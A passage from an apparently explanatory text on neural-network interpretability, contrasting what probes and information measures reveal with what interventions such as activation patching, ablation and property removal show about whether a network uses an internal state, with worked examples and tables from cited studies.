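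| Unit | Bits about i + j | Bits about k | Bits about the output | Does setting it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i + j | 4.03 | 0 | 1.03 | No |
| i + j + k | 1.03 | 0.32 | 4.35 | Yes |
| k | 0 | 3.32 | 0.32 | No |

A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first unit, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. If the input is 1, 2, 3 and we set the first unit to 9, the output is still 6. Someone who relied on the probe would wrongly conclude that the network adds i and j there and then adds k. The unit the network does use to compute the output has only a quarter as much information about i + j.

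In this network, the unit with the most information about the output happens to be the one the output depends on, but choosing a unit this way isn't reliable either. A fourth unit that also held i + j + k but had an output weight of zero would also have 4.35 bits of information about the output. Interchange interventions would identify all three idle units, because swapping in their values from another input doesn't change the output.

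Geiger and colleagues chose those weights by hand, and training might remove information that a network doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present.

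In a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the figure was 82.9%. Results were similar for whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which contained it before task training began. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal to each other, as before.

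In a synthetic experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at a random later place in half of the strings. The *c* varied during training and was useless for the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. This answers the possible objection that a network that never sees the present tense has no occasion to learn to ignore it. The *c* was harder to detect in networks with smaller hidden states, so spare capacity may be part of the reason why useless information survives.

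Ravichander and colleagues note that a probe shows only that something correlated with the property is present. Barez and colleagues point out that a part-of-speech probe, for instance, may be detecting word frequency.

Their networks are old and small, but recent work finds the same gap in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that uses the states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

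*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that the probe that fits the data best can be the worst at finding directions that affect a model's output. In Llama-2-7B, linear probes trained by ordinary least squares had the lowest error on the sampled data, but shifting the states along the directions they found barely changed the output. The states hardly vary along those directions. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, found directions that did steer the output, but the researchers had used interventions to choose the size of the penalty.

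Testing the probes on fresh data exposed the problem in Llama, but not in a second experiment based on a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unobserved states emit symbols. In that experiment, the ineffective probe's error on fresh data was still less than a tenth of the effective probe's.

### Effect without dependence

Suppose a network's output y is the XOR of two internal bits, a and b, so y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. If a and b are independent and fair, then I(a; y) = 0 and I(a; y | b) = 1 bit, the same values as for the two coin flips. Yet flipping a always flips y.

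A researcher who intervenes can still miss this effect by looking only at averages. Setting a to 1 on every run makes y equal 1 on half of the runs, and so does setting a to 0. The effect appears only if the researcher compares each altered run with the unaltered run on the same input. The mutual information between a and y is zero even when the researcher sets a at random. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) uses an example of this kind to argue against a proposal to measure causal strength by that quantity.

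Now suppose that a is a copy of b. The two bits always agree, so y is always 0. Because y never varies, every mutual information with y is 0, including I(a; y) and I(a; y | b). But flipping a without flipping b changes y to 1. *Quantifying causal influences* points out that the link from a to y still matters, because without it y would not be 0 for both values of b.

When a and b are independent, measuring them together reveals the dependence, because the pair carries 1 bit of information about y. Zero mutual information for a single neuron or token position is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. When a copies b, no measurement of the undisturbed network would reveal the effect on y.

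### Predicting a response does not make states interchangeable

A dependence can be real and concern a causal response without supporting the conclusion a researcher wants. Truong had good evidence of dependence before his matching result failed a placebo control. He trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. At chosen snapshots, he tripled the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) for 200 training steps and recorded how much this changed the test loss 500 steps after the snapshot.

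The response was a stable property of the snapshot. Truong continued each of 114 snapshots from 20 fresh runs six times, three with the change and three without it. After he removed the effects of run and seed, differences between snapshots accounted for 93.4% of the variance in the response, and random variation between continuations accounted for the rest. By 2,000 steps, the share due to snapshots had fallen to 53%.

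The fifteen internal measurements predicted part of this response. Truong removed what weight norm and loss could explain, and compared each snapshot only with the average of its own run. The measurements explained 9.5% to 17.5% of the remaining variation in runs he had left out of the fitting. They rarely explained as much when the responses were shuffled (p between 0.0005 and 0.005). But he had developed the method partly on the same runs, and has not repeated this result on new ones.

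The attempt to find snapshots in different runs that would respond alike failed. Such matching requires snapshots with similar measurements to have similar responses, which may not hold even when some function of the measurements predicts the response. Suppose each snapshot has two measurements, one equal to the response and the other pure noise with a hundred times the spread. A function that returns the first measurement predicts the response perfectly, but a search for the nearest snapshot will match snapshots almost entirely on noise.

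The failure doesn't rule out a match. When Truong planted an artificial signal in the measurements, his test detected it reliably only at about 7.7 times the strength he had measured in the real data. The study also covers only one task, one architecture and one intervention.

Two hidden states can give the same probe reading and still not be interchangeable inside the network, because they may differ in ways the probe doesn't measure.

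### What a dependence does establish

The strongest conclusion from mutual information is a negative one. Let M be a state, or a set of states, that lies on every path from a property Z of the input to the output Y. The output then depends on Z only through M, and the data-processing inequality gives

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; M)

If M is a bottleneck and has no information about Z on some set of inputs, neither does the output. In the addition network, the second unit is a bottleneck. Suppose the inputs are restricted to those where i and j differ, and Z records which is larger. Swapping i and j changes Z but not i + j + k, so the second unit has no information about Z. Nobody could therefore tell from the output which digit was larger, no matter what the idle units hold.

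The conclusion is about information, not influence. If the bottleneck holds a XOR b, neither the bottleneck nor the output has any information about a, but changing a still changes the output every time.

In a transformer, the final state at the last position is a bottleneck for the next token. At an earlier layer, the bottleneck is the set of states at all positions so far, because attention can carry information around any single state. The state at the end of a couplet's first line is therefore not a bottleneck for the rhyme.

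Injectivity also makes the premise hard to satisfy, because a whole state that identifies its prompt has information about every property that varies across the prompts. The inference is more useful for a narrower part of the network that the computation has to pass through, such as a single unit or a state to which the network itself adds noise. A probe that performs at chance does not establish the premise, since the next layer may extract information that the probe misses. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one, but this holds only if the probe is thorough.

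The inequality also gives a necessary condition for some claims of use. If the output depends on a property only through one state, that state must have at least as much information about the property as the output has. In the invented couplet network, the last word of the first line and the rhyme share 0.278 bits. If a state at the line break had only 0.1 bits of information about that word, it could not be the only route between them, and a researcher could reject the claim that it is without intervening on the network.

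A suitable comparison can also show that training caused a network to encode something, which is a causal claim about a different link. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, studied a language model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The text showed only the first and last positions, and a probe tried to read the positions in between from the hidden states. They compared the probe's accuracy on the true rules of the language, M, with its accuracy on alternative rules, M′, under which the same commands mean something else. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy when the model trains on rules A and the probe trains and is tested on rules B. If

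acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M),

then a higher accuracy on the true rules implies

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) > 0

The left-hand side is the accuracy the probe would lose if the model had trained on the alternative rules, so some of the probe's success comes from what the model learned. (A second condition gives the same conclusion with the roles of M and M′ reversed.) The condition involves a model that nobody has trained, so researchers have to argue that it holds. The result shows that training put the positions into the states, but not that the model uses them to write programs.

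Finally, dependence helps researchers choose what to test. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) notes that probing every layer takes little compute, while intervening on every layer takes a lot. It found informative probes in two models that handle both images and text, then intervened at the layer identified by probing in each model. In Chameleon-7B, changing the state along one direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points. In the part of BAGEL that interprets its input, the effect was −7.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Removing larger sets of directions from BAGEL did not isolate the property either. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with the model's general capacity, so that an intervention can't remove one without damaging the other.

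## Checking the assumptions that would make a dependence causal evidence

Epidemiologists often infer causes from observational data by making assumptions about how the data arose. If the same assumptions held for a neural network, a dependence between a hidden state and the output could show, without any intervention, that the network uses the state. A network satisfies some of these assumptions better than almost any natural system does, but it completely violates others.

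### Four assumptions applied to a network

Under the *causal Markov condition*, a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect, given its direct causes. This holds for a network's full wiring diagram if the whole prompt is treated as one variable, because each state is a fixed function of the states that feed into it. The condition can fail for summaries of states. Suppose a state consists of two numbers and a researcher records only the first. If the next layer uses the second, that layer will still depend on the prompt even when the first number is known, and information will seem to have bypassed the state.

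The *no-cancellation assumption* (called faithfulness in causal discovery) is that variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it. XOR violates this assumption. So does any network without internal noise, because the prompt determines both the hidden state and the output, which makes them independent given the prompt. Many causal discovery methods delete the arrow between two variables if they become independent given a third. Such a method would delete every arrow from a hidden state to the output if it were applied to a noiseless network with the prompt among the variables.

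Epidemiologists worry most about the assumption of *no unmeasured common cause*. In a network, researchers can record the prompt, every state and the random seeds, but recording a common cause helps only if the analysis adjusts for it. The prompt affects every state and the output, so a study that compares only states, labels and outputs omits a common cause. Adjusting for one feature of the prompt, such as the last word of a line, leaves its other features as possible common causes.

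Finally, the supposed cause must still vary once the other causes are fixed. *Quantifying causal influences* points out that, even with a known causal graph, observation can't show how a mechanism responds to combinations of inputs that never occur. In a noiseless network, each state occurs only with the prompts that produce it.

Adjusting for the whole prompt removes the common cause, but it also removes all the variation in the state. Adjusting for only part of the prompt keeps some variation, but the rest of the prompt may then explain the dependence, and more data of the same kind will not resolve this.

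### Two networks with identical data

A simpler version of the relay and bypass networks uses only three bits. The input x is a fair bit, and the hidden state h copies it. The output y copies h in the relay network and x in the bypass network. In both networks, all three bits are 0 on half of the runs and 1 on the other half, so I(h; y) is 1 bit. Given x, neither h nor y varies, so I(h; y | x) is 0. As before, only an intervention distinguishes the two networks. If someone sets h to 1 on every run, y is always 1 in the relay network but is 1 on only half of the runs in the bypass network.

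Now add noise that flips h on a random 10% of runs, independently of x. An observer of the relay network who knows x is uncertain about y only because of the flips. That uncertainty is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits,

and learning h removes all of it. In the bypass network, x alone determines y, so h has nothing to add.

| | Bypass network | Relay network |
|---|---|---|
| I(h; y), no noise | 1 | 1 |
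| I(h; y given x), no noise | 0 | 0 |
| I(h; y), 10% flips | 0.531 | 1 |
| I(h; y given x), 10% flips | 0 | 0.469 |

With noise, observation is enough to tell the networks apart, but only because of three assumptions.

The noise at h must be independent of anything else that affects y. If the same random bit flipped both h and y in the bypass network, I(h; y | x) would also be 0.469 bits, although h has no effect on y.

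The researcher must also record x. Without it, only I(h; y) is available, which is 0.531 bits in the bypass network even though h has no effect there.

Third, the researcher must know the wiring. If y came before h, noise affected y, and h copied y, the data would exactly match those of the noisy relay network. The wiring of a real network rules out this reversed order.

The 0.469 bits are the entropy of the noise and do not measure how strongly h affects y. With flips on 1% of runs, the figure drops to 0.081 bits, although y still copies h every time. Under the three assumptions, a positive value shows that h affects y, but a value near zero may mean only that there was little noise.

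### Where a real network has variation

Language models have one source of randomness in normal use, the choice of each token. The choice depends on the model's probabilities and on a random number that affects nothing else, so among runs with the same preceding text it is a randomised experiment. If a model has written the first line of a couplet up to its last word, and the software picks *fright* on some runs and *fear* on others, the difference between the second lines is the causal effect of that word. Comparing runs with different earlier text requires adjusting for that text, because it affects both the choice and the rhyme. Greedy sampling provides no such experiment, because it always picks the most probable token.

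However, this experiment randomises the token, not a hidden state. The states that produced the probabilities were the same on every run, so their effects remain unknown. The states computed after the choice all depend on the new token, which makes the token a common cause of both the rhyme and the state at the line break. The rhyme would depend on the sampled word whether the model relays the rhyme through that state or bypasses it.

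Dropout randomises a network's internal states during training by setting randomly chosen units to zero. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but if researchers leave it on and record which units it removed, they can compare runs on the same prompt with and without a given unit. The difference estimates the effect of removing that unit while others are also missing at random. It doesn't show what would happen if the unit held its value from a different prompt, which researchers need to know to test a claim about a particular property.

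Researchers can also inject noise themselves. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare this to tracing a river by adding a dye that does not occur in it. The noise is generated independently of the rest of the system, so if another part comes to share information with it, the noise must have influenced that part. A little dye can trace the undisturbed river because flows of water add up, but information flows do not, so the spread of injected noise does not directly measure the information flow in the undisturbed system.

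Injecting noise is an intervention. Adding independent noise to many units makes it possible to test them all in a single set of runs, which is more practical than setting one state at a time. Weak noise tests only values close to those the network normally produces, while strong noise may push the network into states that never occur in normal use.

### Measures defined through interventions

Mutual information can also be calculated for the distribution that an intervention produces. Ay and Polani define the *information flow* from h to y as the mutual information the two would share if someone set h at random, with its usual frequencies but regardless of the prompt:

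I(h → y) = Σ p(h) p(y | do(h)) log₂ [ p(y | do(h)) / Σ p(h′) p(y | do(h′)) ]

The outer sum runs over h and y, and the inner sum over all values h′ that could have been set. In the three-bit example without noise, the flow from h to y is 1 bit in the relay network and 0 in the bypass network.

The definition also allows a researcher to hold other variables fixed. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, a fair bit sets two states, a and b, which are always equal, and the output copies a. The conditional mutual information between a and the output given b is 0, because b already reveals the bit. If the researcher instead sets b, a still follows the original bit, and the flow from a to the output is 1 bit.

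They then make the output a coin flip when a and b differ. In the undisturbed system a and b never differ, so the data stay the same, but the flow falls to 0.31 bits. Both versions fit the same causal graph, so the graph and unlimited data together cannot determine the flow. In a neural network, the weights fix the response to every combination, including those that never occur, and a researcher can find that response by running the network.

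The choice of which variables to hold fixed matters a great deal. Suppose we measure the flow from h to y in the noiseless relay network while also setting x. Setting x determines h, so h has no variation left to pass on, and the flow is 0 although y copies h. *Quantifying causal influences* makes this criticism and proposes a different measure, *causal strength*. Imagine cutting the arrow from h to y and feeding the open end with random values that have h's usual frequencies but no connection to x. The causal strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. If y has two causes, h and x, this is

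C(h → y) = Σ p(x, h, y) log₂ [ p(y | x, h) / Σ p(y | x, h′) p(h′) ]

where the inner sum again runs over h′. Causal strength splits into two parts, the conditional mutual information I(h; y | x) and the average divergence of p(y | x) from its version after the cut. In the relay network with 10% flips these are 0.469 and 0.531 bits, and without noise they are 0 and 1. Either way the strength is 1 bit. The second part restores what conditioning on x hides.

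Researchers can carry out the cut by shuffling the recorded values of h across runs and giving y the shuffled value, while everything else keeps the original. For the noiseless relay network, this means running combinations of x and h that never occur naturally. The measure avoids the problem of missing variation only because it uses information that observation does not provide.

Causal strength can also mislead when a network has redundant connections. Suppose a bit is copied into five states and the output is their majority value. Cutting any one or two of the arrows into the output changes nothing, so each arrow has a strength of 0, but cutting all five removes 1 bit of dependence. A researcher who tests one arrow at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

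*Quantifying causal influences* suggests that the best measure may depend on what it is used for, and does not claim that other measures are wrong. *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* (2015) also finds that the strength of a link is far harder to define universally than its existence, but still uses a form of conditional mutual information to measure it.

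### Transfer entropy

A popular alternative uses time order instead of interventions. The *transfer entropy* from one time series to another is the information that the first one's past adds about the second one's present, for an observer who already knows the second one's past:

T(X → Y) = I(Y now; X past | Y past)

A language model's hidden states and the text it generates are both time series, but the transfer entropy from the states to the text is exactly 0. The text so far, including the prompt, determines all the hidden states computed from it, so they add no information about the next token beyond what that text provides. The transfer entropy is 0 even though the model computes the probabilities of every next token from those states.

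Noise makes the value positive without making it a good measure of influence. In an example from *Quantifying causal influences*, two series of bits copy each other at every step, with a small chance of error. The formulas there give these values in bits for the influence of one series on the other:

| Chance of error | Transfer entropy | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.919 |
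| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.989 |

As the copying becomes more reliable, each series depends more strongly on the other, but transfer entropy falls towards zero because Y's own past already reveals what X was.

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object that transfer entropy also attributes influence to the wrong source. Let X be a series of fair coin flips, and let each value of Y be the XOR of the previous values of X and Y. Predicting Y requires both pasts together, and X's past alone gives no information about it. Yet the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which suggests that all the information in Y comes from X. The same reasoning would attribute all of it to Y, because Y's own past also adds 1 bit once X's past is known.

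If a series Z records the XOR of two independent series X and Y, the transfer entropy from either one to Z is 0, although both influence Z. Also conditioning on the other series raises each value to 1 bit, but Z has only 1 bit of entropy, so the two values can't be separate contributions.

James and colleagues trace these errors to the belief that conditioning subtracts a variable's influence. Conditioning removes information that the two sources share, but it also adds information that only their combination provides. They conjecture that Ay and Polani's flow has the same flaw. In the example with Z, the flow does assign 1 bit to each source when a researcher sets the other one. This is a problem for dividing the credit between X and Y, but the flow still correctly shows whether changing X changes Z.

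### Tracking a message through a network

Transfer entropy doesn't show what the information is about. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) follow a chosen *message* M, such as which picture an animal saw, through a system. They designed their measure for neuroscience and deliberately based it on observation alone. They started from the requirement that if no connection carries information about the message at one step, none may carry it at a later step.

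Plain mutual information, measured one connection at a time, can miss a message that the connections transmit together. Suppose one connection transmits M XOR N, where M and N are independent fair bits, and another transmits N. Neither signal alone has any information about M, but a receiver can combine them to recover it. Conditioning each signal on all the others detects the message in this case, but fails if the system sends both signals twice, because each signal's duplicate already contains everything it could add.

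Their definition therefore searches over subsets. A connection E carries *M-information flow* if there is some set S of other connections at the same step for which

I(M; signal on E | signals on S) > 0

This meets the requirement, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the three-bit example, if the message M is x, h carries M-information flow in both the relay network and the bypass network. The connection that transmits N also counts as carrying M-information flow, although N is pure noise.

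Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether these flows can at least predict the effects of editing a trained network. They knew that no general guarantee was possible, because a unit can carry a large flow and still have no effect on the output, as in the addition network. A unit independent of the message can also act as a gate that lets the message through or blocks it, so removing that unit changes the output even though it carried no flow.

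They trained small classifiers on biased data and tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute such as sex. They defined a unit's flow for each message as the largest conditional mutual information between the message and the unit's activation, given any subset of the other units in its layer. They multiplied this by the absolute weight of each outgoing connection to get the connection's flow. Then they removed connections one at a time and measured the change in accuracy and in bias (how well the output predicts the protected attribute). They repeated the analysis on 100 networks with different random starts.

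The table lists the correlations between a connection's flow and the change in accuracy or bias after its removal, from the first layer of connections measured to the last. A negative value means that removing connections with larger flows reduced accuracy or bias more.

| Data and network | Label flow and accuracy | Attribute flow and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
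| Census, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Digit images, five hidden layers | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, 0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, 0.03, 0.12 |

The strongest correlation, −0.77, means that the flow accounts for about 59% of the variance in the effect. In the digit network, the strongest correlation corresponds to less than 4%. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that single connections matter little in a network of that size, though it had only six units in each hidden layer. They attribute the weak results in final layers to redundancy, because two output units encode the same yes-or-no answer.

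The success in small networks may come partly from the weights. The weight is a factor in the flow, and deleting a connection with a large weight tends to change the output more, whatever the connection carries. Comparing the flow with the weights alone would show how much the information adds.

Venkatesh and colleagues also shrank the weights of connections or units with a high ratio of attribute flow to label flow. On the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Choosing by the opposite ratio increased bias and reduced accuracy. On the census data, random choices gave results between the two. Comparing the two rankings gives better evidence that the information matters, since they use the same weights and differ in which flow they favour.

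They answer yes to the question in their title, but note that the suggested edits varied widely in effectiveness and that they had not tested the method rigorously enough for use in real systems. The results support using flows to choose which interventions to try first in a language model, but even that is an extrapolation, since the correlations nearly vanished in the largest network tested.

### Matching claims to evidence

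Joshi and colleagues propose a general check for such gaps between evidence and claim. It uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened on one particular input if something had been different. In this check, researchers first state the exact quantity that would answer their question, then ask whether their data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If so, the quantity is *identified*. In the noiseless three-bit example, the effect of h on y is not identified from observation, because the same data fit both an effect of 1 bit and no effect.

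If replacing the states of some components changes a behaviour, those components are sufficient to shift it under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues point out that this does not show that they are necessary, because other components may be able to produce the same behaviour.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. That figure depends on how the study classified verbs. For example, it treated *encodes* as potentially counterfactual, but many researchers use the word to mean only that a state carries information. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such wording may reflect convention and do not present the result as a measure of how many findings are wrong.

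The paper also treats counterfactual claims as much harder to verify than claims about interventions. This is clearly true in medicine, because nobody can treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. But we can run a noiseless network again on the same prompt with one state changed and directly observe the alternative output. We still have to decide what else to hold fixed and make sure that the new state changes only the intended property. The paper lists as an open question when replacing a state in a transformer amounts to a proper counterfactual.

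A more basic objection is that identification may be unnecessary. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability should be judged by success on measurable tasks chosen as proxies for an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is evidence about the goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would solve the task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed.

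That example supports testing on changed data at least as much as it supports causal identification, and a developer could run such tests without any causal theory. If the goal is an alarm that predicts refusals, a probe that keeps working on new kinds of prompts may be good enough. But accurate prediction is still not enough to show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

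## Intervening on an internal state to test whether it is used

Researchers can directly test whether a network uses an internal state by changing that state and running the rest of the network. The result depends on the new value they choose, and most errors in these experiments come from that choice.

### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching replaces the value of an internal state on one input with its value on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with *Paris* and "The Colosseum is in" with *Rome*. By convention, the first prompt is called clean and the second corrupted, although the second is also an ordinary prompt.

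1. Choose two prompts that differ in one property and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
2. Run the network on both, recording the hidden states and the outputs.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one state with the clean run's state from the same layer and position. Everything after it runs as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean output.

A common measure for the last step is the difference between two logits, the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Suppose the logit of *Paris* minus the logit of *Rome* is 5 on the clean run, −3 on the corrupted run and 1 on the patched run. The normalised effect is

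(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean output. Values can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the two prompts give nearly the same output, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is useless.

The normalised effect depends on the scale used to measure it. If only *Paris* and *Rome* are possible, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities of 0.993, 0.047 and 0.731 for *Paris*. Using these probabilities instead of the logit differences changes the normalised effect to 0.72, even though the network is the same.

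Some patches succeed regardless of how the network works. Replacing the states at every position of one layer always gives an effect of 1, because the rest of the network then receives exactly what it received on the clean run. Replacing the top layer's state at the last position also always gives an effect of 1. A patch is informative when the patched run's own input can still affect the output through states that were not replaced.

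A successful patch also doesn't show which property encoded in the state changed the answer. The state might encode the city, the country or the landmark itself. To test this, a researcher can patch the same state into a prompt that asks when the Colosseum was built. If the model then gives the Eiffel Tower's date, the state encodes more than the city.

### What each intervention tests

| Intervention | What changes | Question it answers |
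|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's output becomes zero, an average, or its value on a random other prompt | Does the behaviour survive without the component's normal contribution? |
| Property removal | The state loses the directions that reveal one property | Does the behaviour survive without that property at this point? |
| Activation patching | The state takes its value from a chosen other input | Does this state pass on the difference between the two inputs? |
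| Path patching | The new value reaches only one chosen later component | Does the effect travel along this route? |
| Steering | The state has a fixed vector added to it | Can this direction push the behaviour? |

Steering provides the least evidence about how a network normally operates, because a large enough change to an internal state may alter the output even if the network never produces that change itself. It is still the right test for someone who only wants to control the model.

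Path patching separates effects that the other methods add together. If a state affects the output both directly and through a later layer, ordinary patching measures the sum. To isolate the direct effect, the researcher patches the state but holds the later layer at its original value.

Ablation mainly tests necessity, and patching a clean state into a corrupted run tests sufficiency. The two tests can give conflicting results even in a network with two units that each copy a one-bit input. In the redundant version of this network, the output is 1 if either unit is 1, while in the joint version it is 1 only if both are.

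| Intervention | Redundant version | Joint version |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, set one unit to 0 | Output stays 1 | Output falls to 0 |
| Input 1, set both units to 0 | Output falls to 0 | Output falls to 0 |
| Input 0, set one unit to 1 | Output rises to 1 | Output stays 0 |

In the redundant network, removing either unit alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the output, so ablating one unit at a time would miss both, as with the bit copied into five states. Patching single units from the clean run into the corrupted run identifies both units in the redundant network but neither in the joint network, where single-unit ablation identifies both. Showing that a component is unnecessary therefore requires ablating groups of components, and showing that it is insufficient requires patching groups. The number of groups grows too fast to test them all in a large model.

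### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) aimed to replace probing with a test of whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's final hidden states, then projected the states so that the probe could no longer do so. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on the projected states, until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). BERT then predicted words from the altered states. Its accuracy before the projections was 94%, because the words were visible in the input.

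Any damage to a state can hurt predictions, so they also removed an equal number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
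| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, yet removing the information about those boundaries slightly improved the network's predictions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance (p = 0.871). They concluded that a probe's accuracy on a property does not show how much the network relies on that property.

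The conclusion is sound, but the correlation is poor evidence for it. With six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Raw accuracy also overstates how well the named-entity probe does, since the probe beats always guessing the most common label by only 7 points. Ranking the probes by their margin over that baseline raises the correlation with the loss of accuracy to 0.77. Ranking the properties by loss of accuracy also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them leaves very little information of any kind.

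Elazar and colleagues included a second control for this problem, in which they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. Removing grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other information too.

The random control failed when Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three of the properties. They compared INLP with two more economical methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the one from the average state of all other labels to the average state of that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each cell gives word accuracy after targeted removal and after random removal, in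 per cent:

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones for two of the three properties. With the other methods, targeted removal always did more damage, so the finding that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the effect is much smaller. Removing grammatical relations caused a 7-point drop with LEACE, compared with 85 points with INLP.

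Even this control is easier to pass than it looks, because it matches the number of directions removed but not how much the states vary along them. 41 random directions out of 768 may carry little information that the network uses. A stricter control would remove directions along which the states vary as much as along the targeted ones. The difference in effect between kinds of words is more persuasive evidence. Removing the coarse part of speech with either economical method cut accuracy on determiners such as *the* from 88% to about 21%, but left accuracy on verbs unchanged.

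### Measuring whether the edit did what it should

An attempt to remove a property from an internal state may leave some of it behind, which can make the property look unused even if the network uses it. The attempt may also erase other information, which can make an unused property look important. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both failures with separately trained validation probes.

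*Completeness* is how close the validation probe's prediction comes to the intended result. Suppose the property is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If an edit is meant to change the subject to plural, and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. An edit meant to remove the property should leave the probe at 0.5 for each. If the probe instead gives singular 0.8, it is 0.3 from that target out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4.

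*Selectivity* here means how little the edit changes the probe's predictions for other properties, on the same scale from 0 to 1. (Hewitt and Liang used the word for something else.) *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The other property was the number of a distracting noun, such as *keys* in "the boy with the keys". The scores are for the final layer, at each method's best setting:

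| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear change of value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear change of value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear change of value) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (nonlinear change of value) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, but it moves the state to the other value of the property they detect instead of erasing that property. The nonlinear methods adjust the state until a nonlinear probe predicts the other value. These methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

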